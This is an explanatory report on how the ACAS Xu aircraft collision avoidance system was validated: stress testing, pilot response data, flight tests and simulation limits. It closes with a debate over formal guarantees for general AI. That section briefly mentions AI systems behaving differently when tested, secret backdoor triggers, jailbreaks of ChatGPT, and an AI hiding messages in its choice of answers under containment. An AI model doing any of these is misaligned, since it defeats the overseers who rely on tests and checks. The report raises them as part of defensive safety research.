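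Most of Bak and Tran's random batches with different starting altitudes contained no NMAC. By this formula, a batch of 1.5 million flights with no NMAC shows only that the probability of one is below 2 in a million, so unsafe flights may still exist.

The calculation assumes that the encounters are a random sample of those that matter, so it doesn't apply to encounters designed to be difficult. It also assumes that nobody has adjusted the system to do well on the same sample. The developers of ACAS Xu did adjust its costs between two rounds of tests on the difficult classes. Randall Sleight, who led the Johns Hopkins presentation, reported that this removed the hot spots they had meant to investigate. Such tests are meant to find faults so that they can be repaired, but good results on the same classes afterwards are weaker evidence than equally good results on new ones.

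### Searching for likely failures

Experts chose the difficult classes for ACAS Xu by hand, whereas *adaptive stress testing* looks for failures automatically. Katz and colleagues describe it as a way to find the most likely failures with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the highest reward. Aircraft collision avoidance was one of the first uses of adaptive stress testing.

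In adaptive stress testing, a learning program chooses events that an ordinary simulation would draw at random, such as an intruder's acceleration or a sensor error. The program receives a large reward if the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and a penalty for each unlikely event. The penalty is often the negative logarithm of the event's probability, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities.

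Suppose that one NMAC requires a single event with a probability of 1/100, and another requires two independent events with a probability of 1/50 each. The penalties are 4.6 for the first and 2 × 3.9 = 7.8 for the second. The program ranks the first NMAC higher because its penalty is lower, and the first is in fact 25 times as likely (1/100 compared with 1/2,500).

Searching for the most likely failures helps developers find the ones worth fixing, rather than ones that require a long series of improbable events. It doesn't give the total probability of failure, because a thousand unlikely failures can have a higher combined probability than the most likely one. If the search finds no failures, it may have missed some. The estimated likelihood of a failure also depends on the encounter model and the assumed sensor errors.

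### Checking the manufacturer's software

A manufacturer doesn't have to repeat these safety studies, but it must show that its software reproduces the standard algorithm. It does this with the ACAS Xu Test Suite, which contains input files for about 2,600 encounters and the reference version's outputs for them. The manufacturer runs its software on the same inputs and checks that the outputs match within published tolerances.

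About half of the encounters test *correlation*, the step in which the system determines whether signals from different sensors come from the same aircraft. Others make the software execute particular branches of the code, and Barbara Kobzik-Juul, who presented the suite, noted that some of these look odd because the team contrived them for that purpose. Calculating a risk ratio from such encounters would make no sense.

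Passing the suite therefore shows that the software agrees with the reference, while the evidence that the reference is safe comes from the simulations. If the reference algorithm turned the wrong way in a test encounter, software would have to turn the wrong way too in order to pass. The suite also covers only a sample of encounters, so a manufacturer that replaced the tables with neural networks could match all the expected outputs and still differ from the tables elsewhere. The software must also meet DO-178C, the general standard for developing airborne software.

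The second volume of RTCA's standard contains the algorithm and a written commentary. It states that if the two conflict, "the algorithm function is correct". For example, if the commentary said that the system issues an alert when a score is below 10, but the algorithm also issued one at exactly 10, a manufacturer would have to follow the algorithm.

The rule is sensible because analysts simulated the code, not the commentary. An implementation based on the commentary would be a slightly different system without the same evidence. But the rule also means that the commentary can't be used as an independent specification to check the code. Any programming mistake that reviewers missed is part of the standard until someone revises it. The volume also doesn't explain how the designers optimised the tables, so a manufacturer can't check whether the tables match the designers' intentions.

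The standard also offers optional changes, such as a different altitude below which ACAS Xu stops giving advisories (normally 1,000 ft) and a way to make its alerts more or less sensitive. The Test Suite doesn't cover these options, and the developers didn't validate them. A manufacturer that uses them has to make its own safety case.

### Why simulation carries most of the weight

The risk of a mid-air collision is too small to measure in flight tests. Katz and colleagues put the rate for jet airliners at about one in 650 million flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that a new system is at least that safe, the world's jets would have to fly with it for about 1.95 billion hours without a collision, which would take 26 years at the present rate of 75 million hours a year. Tests of close encounters would be quicker, but they would mean flying aircraft at each other.

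Simulation puts no aircraft at risk, and it lets analysts repeat the same encounter with a slower pilot, a worse sensor or a rival system. Because the standard prescribes the algorithm, they can also test the logic that manufacturers must implement. These are strong reasons to rely on simulation, but the simulated world may not resemble the real one.

Flight tests help check that resemblance. The second ACAS Xu flight test took place over Edwards Air Force Base in California between June and August 2017, with 250 scripted encounters. Davies and Wu analysed seven of them, in which a Predator B drone with ACAS Xu met a small crewed aircraft. They fed the recorded flight data to DAIDALUS to see what it would have advised. DAIDALUS gave its warnings 10 to 15 seconds before ACAS Xu's collision avoidance alerts, which fits the 15-second gap reported at the 2020 plenary. In three of the seven encounters,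 ACAS Xu gave no collision avoidance alert at all, and it was not clear whether its configuration was the reason.

Such tests can reveal surprises of this kind but provide little information about rates. Even a random sample of 250 encounters without an NMAC would only have shown that the probability of an NMAC per encounter was below about 1.2%. The 250 test encounters were far from random, because the scripts kept the aircraft safely apart. In the head-on encounters, for example, the scripts offset the two flight paths sideways.

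Developmental flight tests are meant to check the simulation tools, find faults and learn what pilots think of the alerts. Katz and colleagues stress that they are not meant to demonstrate that a system meets its safety requirements. For ACAS Xa, the team flew 279 scripted encounters. Pilots then used the system in ordinary flight across the United States for nine months, which showed that its traffic alerts and tracking software needed changes. The developers of ACAS Xu also changed its algorithm after analysing flight tests.

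Formal proof contributed less directly, by exposing faults in earlier prototypes. RTCA's standard lists hazard analysis, stress testing, and safety and operational validation as the process behind ACAS Xu, and doesn't mention proof. Jeannin and colleagues and Kouskoulas and colleagues had found such faults, but their proofs concerned vertical advisories, so they didn't support the turns that distinguish ACAS Xu from ACAS Xa. The committee also had to decide whether the total risk was acceptable, and such proofs can't estimate that risk.

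### The standard in 2026

A standards catalogue still listed the 2020 edition of RTCA's DO-386 as current in June 2026. EUROCAE listed a draft revision, DO-386A / ED-275A, with a target date of 30 June 2026, so it may have been published since. The revision adds functions for flight near airports, according to RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2024) for the committee. Because the revision changes the algorithm, the results from 2020 don't automatically apply to it.

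The FAA has issued new orders for detect-and-avoid equipment (TSO-C211a) and for the radars it uses (TSO-C212a). Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems* reports that the radar order includes a class designed to support ACAS Xu. A draft of FAA's *TSO-C212a* (2025) says that TSO-C211a sets the minimum standards for each class of detect-and-avoid equipment. DO-365 treats ACAS Xu as Class 3, so a manufacturer would probably get a unit approved under TSO-C211a.

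Europe has moved more slowly. In March 2020, the European co-chairman of the committee expected ACAS Xu to be validated for European airspace by about November 2022, but warned that the date could change. RTCA's *Minutes SC147 WG75 Meeting108* (2025) still lists European detect-and-avoid standards and their validation as agenda items. A European Union regulation (2025) requires large turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry either the current version of TCAS or ACAS Xa, but exempts unmanned aircraft. Most unmanned aircraft in the United States also don't have to carry a collision avoidance system.

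The committee also plans to publish a guidance document in December 2026 on how to validate collision avoidance systems. It is meant to specify the development steps, safety measures and types of encounter model that a new system needs.

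## How well do simulated results predict safety in real airspace?

Simulations show fairly well which encounters a collision avoidance system can resolve when everyone follows its advice. They predict collision rates less reliably, because those also depend on pilots, sensors, equipment and flight procedures. Of these, pilots have made the largest difference in the studies so far. The tests for the ACAS Xu standard assumed that pilots always respond to a first advisory after five seconds, but real pilots sometimes take longer or don't follow the advice at all.

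### How quickly remote pilots respond

*ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019) SC-228 WG 1.3 Results Outbrief* (Monk, Keeler and colleagues, 2020) gives NASA's results from the trials with sixteen pilots of unmanned aircraft. Each pilot flew a simulated MQ-9, a large military drone, with realistic sensor noise, background traffic and retired air traffic controllers on the radio.

In an engineering test before the trials, pilots responded too slowly, taking an average of 7.4 seconds for an advisory to turn, 4.5 seconds for a climb or descent, and 9.1 seconds for both. NASA's team then changed the control station so that it filled in the advised heading or vertical speed automatically and the pilot only had to click "Send". With this change, pilots responded to first advisories in 2.9 seconds on average, and 97% of those responses met the five-second limit. Only 70% of responses to later advisories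 met the stricter limit of 2.5 seconds. The simulations' five-second assumption is therefore reasonable for a control station with this feature, but perhaps not for one without it.

The pilots followed 94% of the vertical advisories. They followed between 88% and 98% of first advisories to turn, but only 51% of later changes to the advised heading. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024) describe the same trials in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* and report that compliance fell from 94% for first advisories to under 50% from the fourth update onwards.

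These figures look worse than they are. A pilot typically received four or five advised headings in one encounter, and many pilots ignored a new one because they were already turning in the right direction. But a pilot who misses the last heading may stop turning too early, which the simulated pilots never do.

The trials also exposed a fault in the pilot's display, which is outside the algorithm. ACAS Xu's guidance on staying well clear shows the pilot which headings and vertical speeds to avoid. In the encounters meant to test this guidance, pilots failed nine times to stay well clear of an intruder that was broadcasting its position. The display caused six of these failures. It converted safe vertical speeds into safe altitudes without accounting for how fast the drone could climb, so some climbs that looked safe on the screen were too slow.

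When only the drone's radar could detect an intruder, pilots had too little time to respond. The early warning lasted about 16 seconds on average, but pilots generally needed about 17 seconds to consult a controller and manoeuvre. In 37 of 65 such encounters, a collision avoidance advisory came before the pilot had acted.

In response to the complaints about changing headings, the developers limited how often the next version of the algorithm could change the heading. NASA tried this version in twelve encounters, with a researcher acting as the pilot. The first update came nearly 12 seconds after the first advisory, up from about 5 seconds, but later updates still followed every 4 or 5 seconds.

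### Pilots who ignore the advice

US airline crews may disregard a TCAS advisory if they can see the other aircraft and be sure of staying clear of it. In *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss studied 80,955 radar recordings in which TCAS first advised a climb or a descent. They counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached at least 400 ft/min in the advised direction within 15 seconds.

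By this definition, pilots responded in 56% of cases. The rate was 62% excluding approaches to parallel runways, where pilots often know about the other aircraft. It fell to 29% when the advisory told a climbing pilot to descend or a descending pilot to climb.

Simulations usually give every pilot the same chance of responding. Londner and Moss, then of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tested whether this matters by simulating nearly four million encounters with TCAS. In one version, pilots had a 66% chance of responding in every encounter, while in the other the chance depended on the encounter but still averaged 66%. The risk ratio was higher in the second version, by 21% when both aircraft had TCAS and by 11% when only one did.

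This is because the simulated pilots were less likely to respond when responding would have helped most. Suppose half of all encounters are severe, with an 80% chance of an NMAC if the pilot does nothing, and the other half are mild, with a 20% chance. Suppose also that following the advice always prevents an NMAC. If pilots respond in 66% of both kinds of encounter, 17% of encounters end in an NMAC. If they respond in 50% of the severe encounters and 82% of the mild ones, the average response rate is still 66%, but 21.8% of encounters end in an NMAC.

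The size of this effect is uncertain. Some of the recorded pilots probably ignored TCAS because they could see the other aircraft during a routine procedure. The simulated encounters with similar geometry were heading for a collision, and a real pilot might have complied in those. A remote pilot can't look out of the cockpit, which removes one common reason for ignoring advice. The percentages therefore don't apply to ACAS Xu, but simulating it with an average compliance rate could give misleading results in the same way.

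### When a sensor error changes the advice

Altimeters are slightly inaccurate. In conventional safety studies, analysts simulate an encounter once without altimeter errors, then add a random error to the final vertical distance between the aircraft. An *agent-based* simulation instead models the aircraft, sensors, avoidance systems and pilots as separate parts that affect one another throughout the encounter. An altimeter error can then change the advisory a pilot receives, and the pilot's manoeuvre can change the other aircraft's advisory.

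*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stroeve, 2023) compared the two methods for TCAS and a development version of ACAS Xa, but did not test ACAS Xu. It used four kinds of encounter, with 50,000 examples of each, all of which would end in an NMAC without a collision avoidance system. The conventional method ran each example once, and the agent-based method ran it 20 times with different random errors. Both aircraft carried the same system, and in this comparison both pilots responded exactly as the standard pilot model prescribes.

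The table shows how far the conventional estimates of NMAC probability fell below the agent-based ones when the only sensor errors were constant altimeter errors.

| Flight paths | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 5.3% too low | 38.8% too low |
| Changes in vertical rate | 7.4% too low | 17.0% too low |
| Both | 5.4% too low | 9.4% too low |

For aircraft flying straight, both methods gave almost no NMACs. The 38.8% error is also large only in relative terms, since the two estimates were about 4 and 7 NMACs per 100,000 encounters.

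Slight differences in sensor error changed the outcome of one encounter in which only one pilot responded. In one run, TCAS told this pilot to level off and then climb, and the aircraft passed 1,380 ft apart vertically. In another, TCAS advised a faster descent, and the aircraft passed only 53 ft apart. Of the 20 runs, 13 ended in an NMAC with TCAS and 5 with ACAS Xa. The conventional method would have missed this danger in the first run, because adding a typical altimeter error of less than 100 ft to a separation of 1,380 ft still leaves the aircraft far apart.

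Stroeve suggests that the error was larger for ACAS Xa because its developers had tuned it in simulations that used the conventional method. That is plausible, though the comparison can't confirm it. In a later paper, Stroeve argues that regulators should test a system with different models from those its designers used, because tests based on the same models will contain the same mistakes.

Pilots mattered most in the 2023 comparison, followed by the flight paths and then the sensors. The next table gives the results for the hardest encounters, which combined turns with changes in vertical rate.

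| Sensors and pilots | NMACs per 100,000 encounters, TCAS | NMACs per 100,000 encounters, ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor errors, standard pilots | 314 | 196 |
| Sensor errors, standard pilots | 393 | 343 |
| Sensor errors; pilots always respond, but their speed varies | 463 | 489 |
| Sensor errors; pilots ignore 10% of first advisories but may follow later ones | 761 | 947 |
| Sensor errors; 10% of pilots ignore every advisory | 1,950 | 2,110 |

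In the last row, both pilots ignore all advice in 1% of encounters, which alone accounts for 1,000 NMACs per 100,000.

ACAS Xa did better than TCAS with standard simulated pilots but worse with less predictable ones. In encounters with only turns or only changes in vertical rate, it still did better than TCAS with all three of the less predictable pilot models. An unrealistic pilot model can favour one system over the other, which matters because the ACAS Xu committee relied on comparisons with other systems.

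These numbers show how sensitive the systems are. They don't estimate how often real aircraft will have an NMAC, because Stroeve drew speeds and manoeuvres evenly from fixed ranges instead of from an encounter model, and every encounter took place at about 12,000 ft.

### Two drones that can't get past each other

Stroeve and two colleagues have also simulated ACAS Xu itself, using the algorithm and tables from the 2020 standard. They first described their model of a remote pilot in *Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu* and published fuller results in 2024. The simulated pilot reads the guidance, may add a safety margin, waits for a set delay and then manoeuvres. For example, if the guidance rules out headings from 22.5° left to 37.5° right, a pilot with a margin of 7.5° avoids headings from 30° left to 45° right. When the guidance allows it, the pilot returns to the original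 course. The full model has 40 adjustable parameters, so it covers much that a simple five-second delay leaves out.

Stroeve and colleagues put two drones with ACAS Xu on collision courses in 72 encounters. They tried 15 combinations of pilot behaviour and ran each encounter once without sensor errors and ten times with them.

Sensor errors often improved the results. When pilots responded quickly to the well-clear guidance in both dimensions, the drones came too close in 2.8% of runs without sensor errors and 0.8% with them. But in each of two combinations in which pilots followed only the advice about turns, at least one of the 720 runs with sensor errors ended in an NMAC, whereas none of the 72 runs without errors did. This is weak evidence that sensor errors raise the NMAC rate, because ten times as many runs gave more chances for a failure. It is still relevant to the prototype networks,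 which advise only turns.

A faster pilot response could also lead to a worse outcome. In one encounter, two drones flew at 120 knots on courses 45° apart, one climbing and the other descending. When the pilots took 14.5 seconds to respond to most changes in guidance, the drones wavered and then passed each other. When the delay was 4.5 seconds, each drone kept turning away, returning towards its course and turning away again until the simulation ended, five minutes after they should have met. Computer scientists call this a *livelock*. When the simulation included sensor errors, the drones escaped the livelock in seven of ten runs.

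The drones in the livelock stayed well clear of each other, so the failure was one of efficiency, not collision avoidance. Stroeve and colleagues expect that real pilots or controllers would usually end the livelock. Their simulated pilots also ignored the right-of-way rules. However, an autopilot that strictly followed the guidance might not escape the livelock. Stroeve later found that a livelock can occur even when only one of the aircraft manoeuvres.

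The drones came too close in 1% to 28% of runs, depending on the combination, when they used the well-clear guidance. Stroeve and colleagues conclude that ACAS Xu doesn't meet the requirements for staying well clear very well. The developers had already reported such failures in about 10% of a large set of encounters. They had optimised the tables to prevent collisions, then derived the well-clear guidance from them. The standards committee had accepted this weakness because the extra failures compared with DAIDALUS were mild.

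### Measuring how well pilots see other aircraft

ASSURE, a research alliance funded by the FAA, used flight tests to study risk ratios in *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024, updated October 2025). The study measured the eyesight and attention of human pilots, not the performance of a detect-and-avoid system. The report is still awaiting FAA review.

The purpose was to find a fair performance target for drones. Pilots of crewed aircraft usually can't see a small drone, so the drone has to do all the avoiding. ASSURE's team at Mississippi State University reasoned that the drone should do this at least as well as two pilots who are looking out for each other.

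Student pilots wearing eye-tracking glasses flew light aircraft with a safety pilot beside them. During the flight, another aeroplane, a helicopter or a drone flew past on a planned path, and a researcher recorded when the student reported seeing it. The students learned the true purpose of the test only afterwards. They had 60 encounters with aeroplanes, 79 with helicopters and 50 with drones. These data and those from an earlier project cover 137 pilots in total.

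The team used these results to model a pilot's chance of seeing an intruder at each moment, based on the intruder's visible size, its distance, the visibility and the pilot's attentiveness. They then simulated thousands of encounters to calculate risk ratios for pilots who turn away after seeing the intruder. For most levels of attentiveness, these ratios were in line with an industry standard for small drones, which sets maximum risk ratios of 0.3 for NMACs and 0.5 for failures to stay well clear.

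The flights measured only whether and when pilots saw the intruder, and the risk ratios came from simulation. The pilots were students at one university, flying in cruise. The results support the target of 0.3 as a reasonable match for human performance, but they don't show that ACAS Xu or any other system meets it.

### The collision over Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an airliner that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. ACAS Xu was not involved.

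The airliner's TCAS worked as designed and warned the crew of nearby traffic about 20 seconds before the collision. It didn't advise a climb or a descent because it suppresses such advice near the ground, and the aircraft were only about 300 ft up. ACAS Xu also normally stops giving advisories below 1,000 ft. Position broadcasts from the helicopter might have given the airliner's crew an earlier warning, but the helicopter wasn't sending them and the airliner had no equipment to receive them.

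The National Transportation Safety Board completed its investigation in early 2026 and found that the FAA had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path and had failed to review the route regularly. It also found that controllers relied too heavily on pilots to keep their aircraft apart by sight. The helicopter's crew had told the controller that they could see the airliner.

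The helicopter was above the route's altitude limit of 200 ft, but even a helicopter at 200 ft near the east bank of the river could pass about 75 ft below an airliner on a normal descent to the runway. This is less than the 100 ft in the definition of an NMAC, so two crews could have had an NMAC even if both followed their procedures exactly.

A simulation of encounters at higher altitudes would not have revealed this danger. Where a system gives no advisories, its risk ratio is 1, however well it performs elsewhere. Reagan National is also in Class B airspace, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory's encounter model for airports leaves out.

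### Monitoring advisories in service

Records of ordinary flights can reveal a dangerous procedure in time to prevent a collision, if someone acts on them. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near Reagan National came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 ft vertically of each other more than 15,000 times. The safety board criticised the FAA for not acting on the data it had.

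A separate network of 22 US radars, called TRAMS, monitors TCAS. When TCAS gives an advisory, the aircraft's transponder sends the details to the ground, and TRAMS stores them with the paths of both aircraft. Londner and Moss, who used these recordings, report that TRAMS had collected more than 700,000 encounters since 2008. Analysts can use the recordings to find out how often TCAS gives advisories, where it gives unnecessary ones, and whether pilots comply.

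TRAMS can't measure the risk ratio directly, because very few of the recorded encounters would have ended in an NMAC without TCAS. It mainly covers the areas around large airports, and most of its radars update only every 4.6 seconds. It doesn't record whether the pilot could see the other aircraft. TRAMS records only encounters in which TCAS gave an advisory, so it misses those in which TCAS should have given one but didn't.

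Even pilot compliance is hard to measure. Stroeve's 2023 study cites European radar data in which pilots ignored or contradicted 10% of first advisories, and 27% of those to climb or descend. In a survey of 3,800 pilots, the noncompliance rate for all advisories was about 11%. The US data suggest a much higher rate for advisories to climb or descend, though the definitions differ. Londner and Moss point out that ignoring an advisory isn't necessarily dangerous, because about half of US advisories occur when the aircraft are already safely separated by 500 ft vertically.

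TCAS never advises turns, so these records don't show how pilots respond to turn advisories. Similar monitoring of ACAS Xu could replace the assumptions about remote pilots with measurements once enough aircraft have flown with the system.

### From a risk ratio to collisions per flight hour

The expected number of collisions per flight hour is the product of four factors:

encounters per flight hour × probability of an NMAC without the system × risk ratio × probability that an NMAC is a collision

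The table gives an example. The second and third values are invented, while the other two are close to figures from earlier sections.

| Factor | Example | Main evidence | Can a proof about the network affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters per flight hour | 0.02 | Recorded traffic | No |
| Probability of an NMAC in an encounter without the system | 0.001 | Encounter model | No |
| Risk ratio | 0.118 | Simulation | Yes, but only the part due to the network's errors |
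| Probability that an NMAC is a collision | 0.1 | Aircraft size and the geometry of near misses | Not directly |

The product is 2.36 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per flight hour, or one collision in about 4.2 million flight hours. If every factor were twice its estimate, the true rate would be 16 times the calculated one.

The risk ratio of 0.118 comes from a simple model of compliance. It assumes that pilots follow the advice in 90% of encounters, and that 2% of the original NMACs remain when they do. When they ignore it, all the NMACs remain. The risk ratio is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.118. Suppose also that network errors cause a quarter of the remaining 2%. A proof can show that such errors are absent or help engineers find and correct them, but it can't remove them itself.

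| Change to the example | Risk ratio | Flight hours per collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 4.2 million |
| No network errors | 0.1135 | 4.4 million |
| Pilots follow the advice in 95% of encounters | 0.069 | 7.2 million |
| The aircraft always follows the advice automatically | 0.020 | 25 million |
| Automatic response and no network errors | 0.015 | 33 million |

Removing every network error lowers the collision rate by only about 4% when human pilots fly the aircraft, because most of the remaining near mid-air collisions happen when pilots ignore the advice. The reduction is 25% when the aircraft responds automatically. A proof would have to cover whole flights under realistic conditions to justify either reduction.

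## What does this case teach about verifying more general learned systems?

ACAS Xu is an unusually favourable case for formal verification. Each prototype network has few inputs and only about 13,300 adjustable weights. The event to avoid, an NMAC, has an agreed definition. Engineers understand how aircraft move, radars have recorded decades of traffic, and the score table supplies a reference answer at every grid point. The prototype networks can still steer an aircraft into a near collision.

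More general systems share few of these advantages. The table compares the prototype networks with a household robot and a *language model agent*, a language model that carries out tasks by running programs, reading web pages and sending messages.

| | Prototype networks | Language model agent | Household robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Five numbers, plus two that select the network | Text, files and web pages of almost any length | Camera images, touch and spoken requests |
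| Unsafe event | An NMAC | No general definition, though particular events are easy to define, such as deleting a file without permission | Clear for collisions and excessive force, unclear for other kinds of harm |
| What follows an output | Aircraft motion, which is well understood, and a pilot's response | Whatever other software and other people do next | The robot's own motion is well understood, but people, pets and clutter are less predictable |
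| Past data | Decades of recorded traffic | Logs of use, but the tasks change as the models improve | Data from one home may not suit another |
| Reference answer | The score table | None for most tasks | None for most tasks |

Size is a further obstacle. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calls a language model with a few billion parameters very small, yet far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. A model with three billion parameters has about 225,000 times as many as one prototype network. Checking every input is also infeasible. A computer can run the HCAS networks on all of their roughly 2.2 million grid points, but a prompt of just 100 tokens (words or parts of words), drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible versions.

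A general system may contain parts that resemble ACAS Xu. For example, a controller that keeps a robot's arm below a set speed has few inputs, a clear limit and familiar physics. Much of the disagreement about verifying advanced AI concerns how much safety such parts can provide.

### The case for guaranteed safety

The most ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), would have developers of powerful AI give quantitative evidence of safety, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Seventeen researchers wrote it, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Reluplex co-author Clark Barrett.

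They argue that testing can't provide this evidence by itself. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer could hide a fault that appears only in response to a secret trigger. An AI system might recognise a test and behave differently during it, which is not a concern with a table of scores. Test results can also go out of date. A self-driving car's record of a million miles without a failure no longer applies once human drivers start to drive more aggressively around such cars. Encounter models go out of date in the same way when air traffic changes.

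The proposal has three parts, each with a counterpart in the ACAS Xu work.

| Part | What it is | Counterpart for ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of what could happen after each output | Equations of motion, with limits on the intruder and the pilot; in simulations, the encounter model |
| Safety specification | A mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable | No NMAC; for the hybrid of network and table, agreement with the table |
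| Verifier | A method that produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification within the world model | Reluplex, KeYmaera, or Bak and Tran's backward search |

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs. The ten Reluplex properties are relations of this kind, and so is agreement with the score table, although the table itself comes from a world model, the MDP.

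The proposal ranks each part by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, and strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where the method at least shows how much of the state space remains unchecked. The simulations behind the ACAS Xu standard would be at about level 3, the level for randomised testing. Their world model would rank higher, at about level 3 out of 5, because experts can inspect the encounter model's probabilities. The HCAS safety proof has a much stronger verifier, but a high rank for one part can't make up for a weakness in another, and its world model is far narrower, with an intruder that flies almost straight at one fixed speed.

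A guarantee also becomes weaker if the world model may be wrong. Suppose the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, and a proof covers *n* steps. The probability that the guarantee holds in the real world is then at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and each step lasts a second, this is 94% for a one-minute encounter but less than 3% for an hour. The true probability may be much higher, but the proof doesn't show that. The proof also doesn't supply ε, which has to come from comparing the model with the world.

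Dalrymple and colleagues reject the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the knowledge that makes such plans work could be stored in billions of weights that nobody can interpret, whereas a safety case needs a model that people can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour may not be able to be both accurate and interpretable, and they suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviour instead of predicting it.

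Their other, stronger reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. Critics of the ACAS Xu work, for example, could object to the assumption that the intruder flies straight because it was explicit in the proofs.

### The case against

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers used a verification tool, PropCheck, to show that the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof didn't cover the descent through the atmosphere or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk.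 Perfect software would therefore have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

Dickson mainly objects that nobody has adequate models of the most serious threats. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, a model might have to simulate a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life. Researchers also lack the starting data. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took years to make and filled 1.4 petabytes.

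Misinformation is harder still. A chatbot's developer can't know who will read an answer or where they will repost it, so it isn't clear whose minds the model of the environment should include. It's also unclear how to specify misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

Some of this criticism targets a stronger claim than the 2024 proposal makes. Dickson describes supporters as seeking proofs of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe pointed out in a reply that the specification can include probabilities of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on such a rate. But those probabilities also have to come from a model, so the approach still needs a good one. Dickson accepts that engineers can estimate how likely a bridge is to fail, but objects to calling such estimates guarantees.

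Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, similarly argues that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time listing specific threats and examining whether each could happen. ACAS Xu gives this view some support, because the researchers who compared its tables with provably safe regions helped the developers most when they found specific dangerous encounters.

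### How far the replies go

*In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) answers both critics. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, argues that a world model doesn't have to be precise as long as it is *sound*, meaning that it includes everything that could really happen. For example, a model can give a correct upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature without predicting the exact temperature. The proofs about vertical advisories used the same idea when they showed that even the slowest permitted climb was fast enough.

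Ammann applies this to viruses. A program could compare each protein in a virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This is a far smaller task than simulating a body, although Ammann says it is still beyond current capabilities. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. The designers of ACAS X faced a similar problem and decided against alerting for every possible manoeuvre because pilots would have received too many alerts.

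Whether a model is sound depends on facts about the world. Ammann's check covers one way for a virus to cause harm. Dickson mentions another route, in which someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA. A proof based only on cell entry would miss this route.

A system can also combine an advanced controller that isn't fully trusted with a simple backup. The proof then only needs to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the advanced controller's next step or two. Jeannin and colleagues did something similar when they tested whether a later advisory could still prevent an NMAC. This makes the specification much smaller, but it requires a safe state and a dependable way to reach it. A robot arm can usually stop, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a self-driving car can't simply switch off its controller in traffic.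 A language model agent that has already sent a confidential file to a stranger may have no safe state to return to.

*Runtime monitoring* checks during operation whether the world still behaves as the model predicts. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The engineers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The approximation worked well, but its error had no proven limit. A monitor could detect when the ball's motion differed from the simulation and switch to a more cautious controller.

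In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but these guarantees are conditional, so it makes sense to monitor the conditions. However, by the time a monitor detects that an intruder is turning faster than the HCAS proof allows, the ownship may already be in a position the proof no longer covers.

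These replies work best in narrow domains, as Ammann largely accepts. Ammann considers the approach unsuitable for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. Electrical grids and supply chains are better candidates. For more capable AI, the plan is to contain the system and release only outputs that pass verification, so nobody has to verify the AI model itself.

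Containing an AI raises a problem that ACAS Xu doesn't have, because the AI might hide a message in its choice of answer. If 1,024 answers all meet the specification, choosing among them can convey 10 bits of information. Ammann therefore suggests also proving that the answer is the only one that meets the specification. The AI can then convey at most one bit, by answering or declining.

Few everyday tasks have a single correct answer. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would meet such conditions, which seems to be the main open question. Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, and to powerful general AI to argue that it is necessary. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up to broad protection, particularly if they secure critical infrastructure. These applications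 could make an attack by a dangerous AI less damaging, but they wouldn't make a general agent safe to use for other tasks.

### What has changed since 2024

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run since mid-2024. It originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

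ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes the first major change to the programme, which had planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, concluded that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of these abilities. So ARIA cancelled the competition and moved £18 million towards software tools for modelling and verification.

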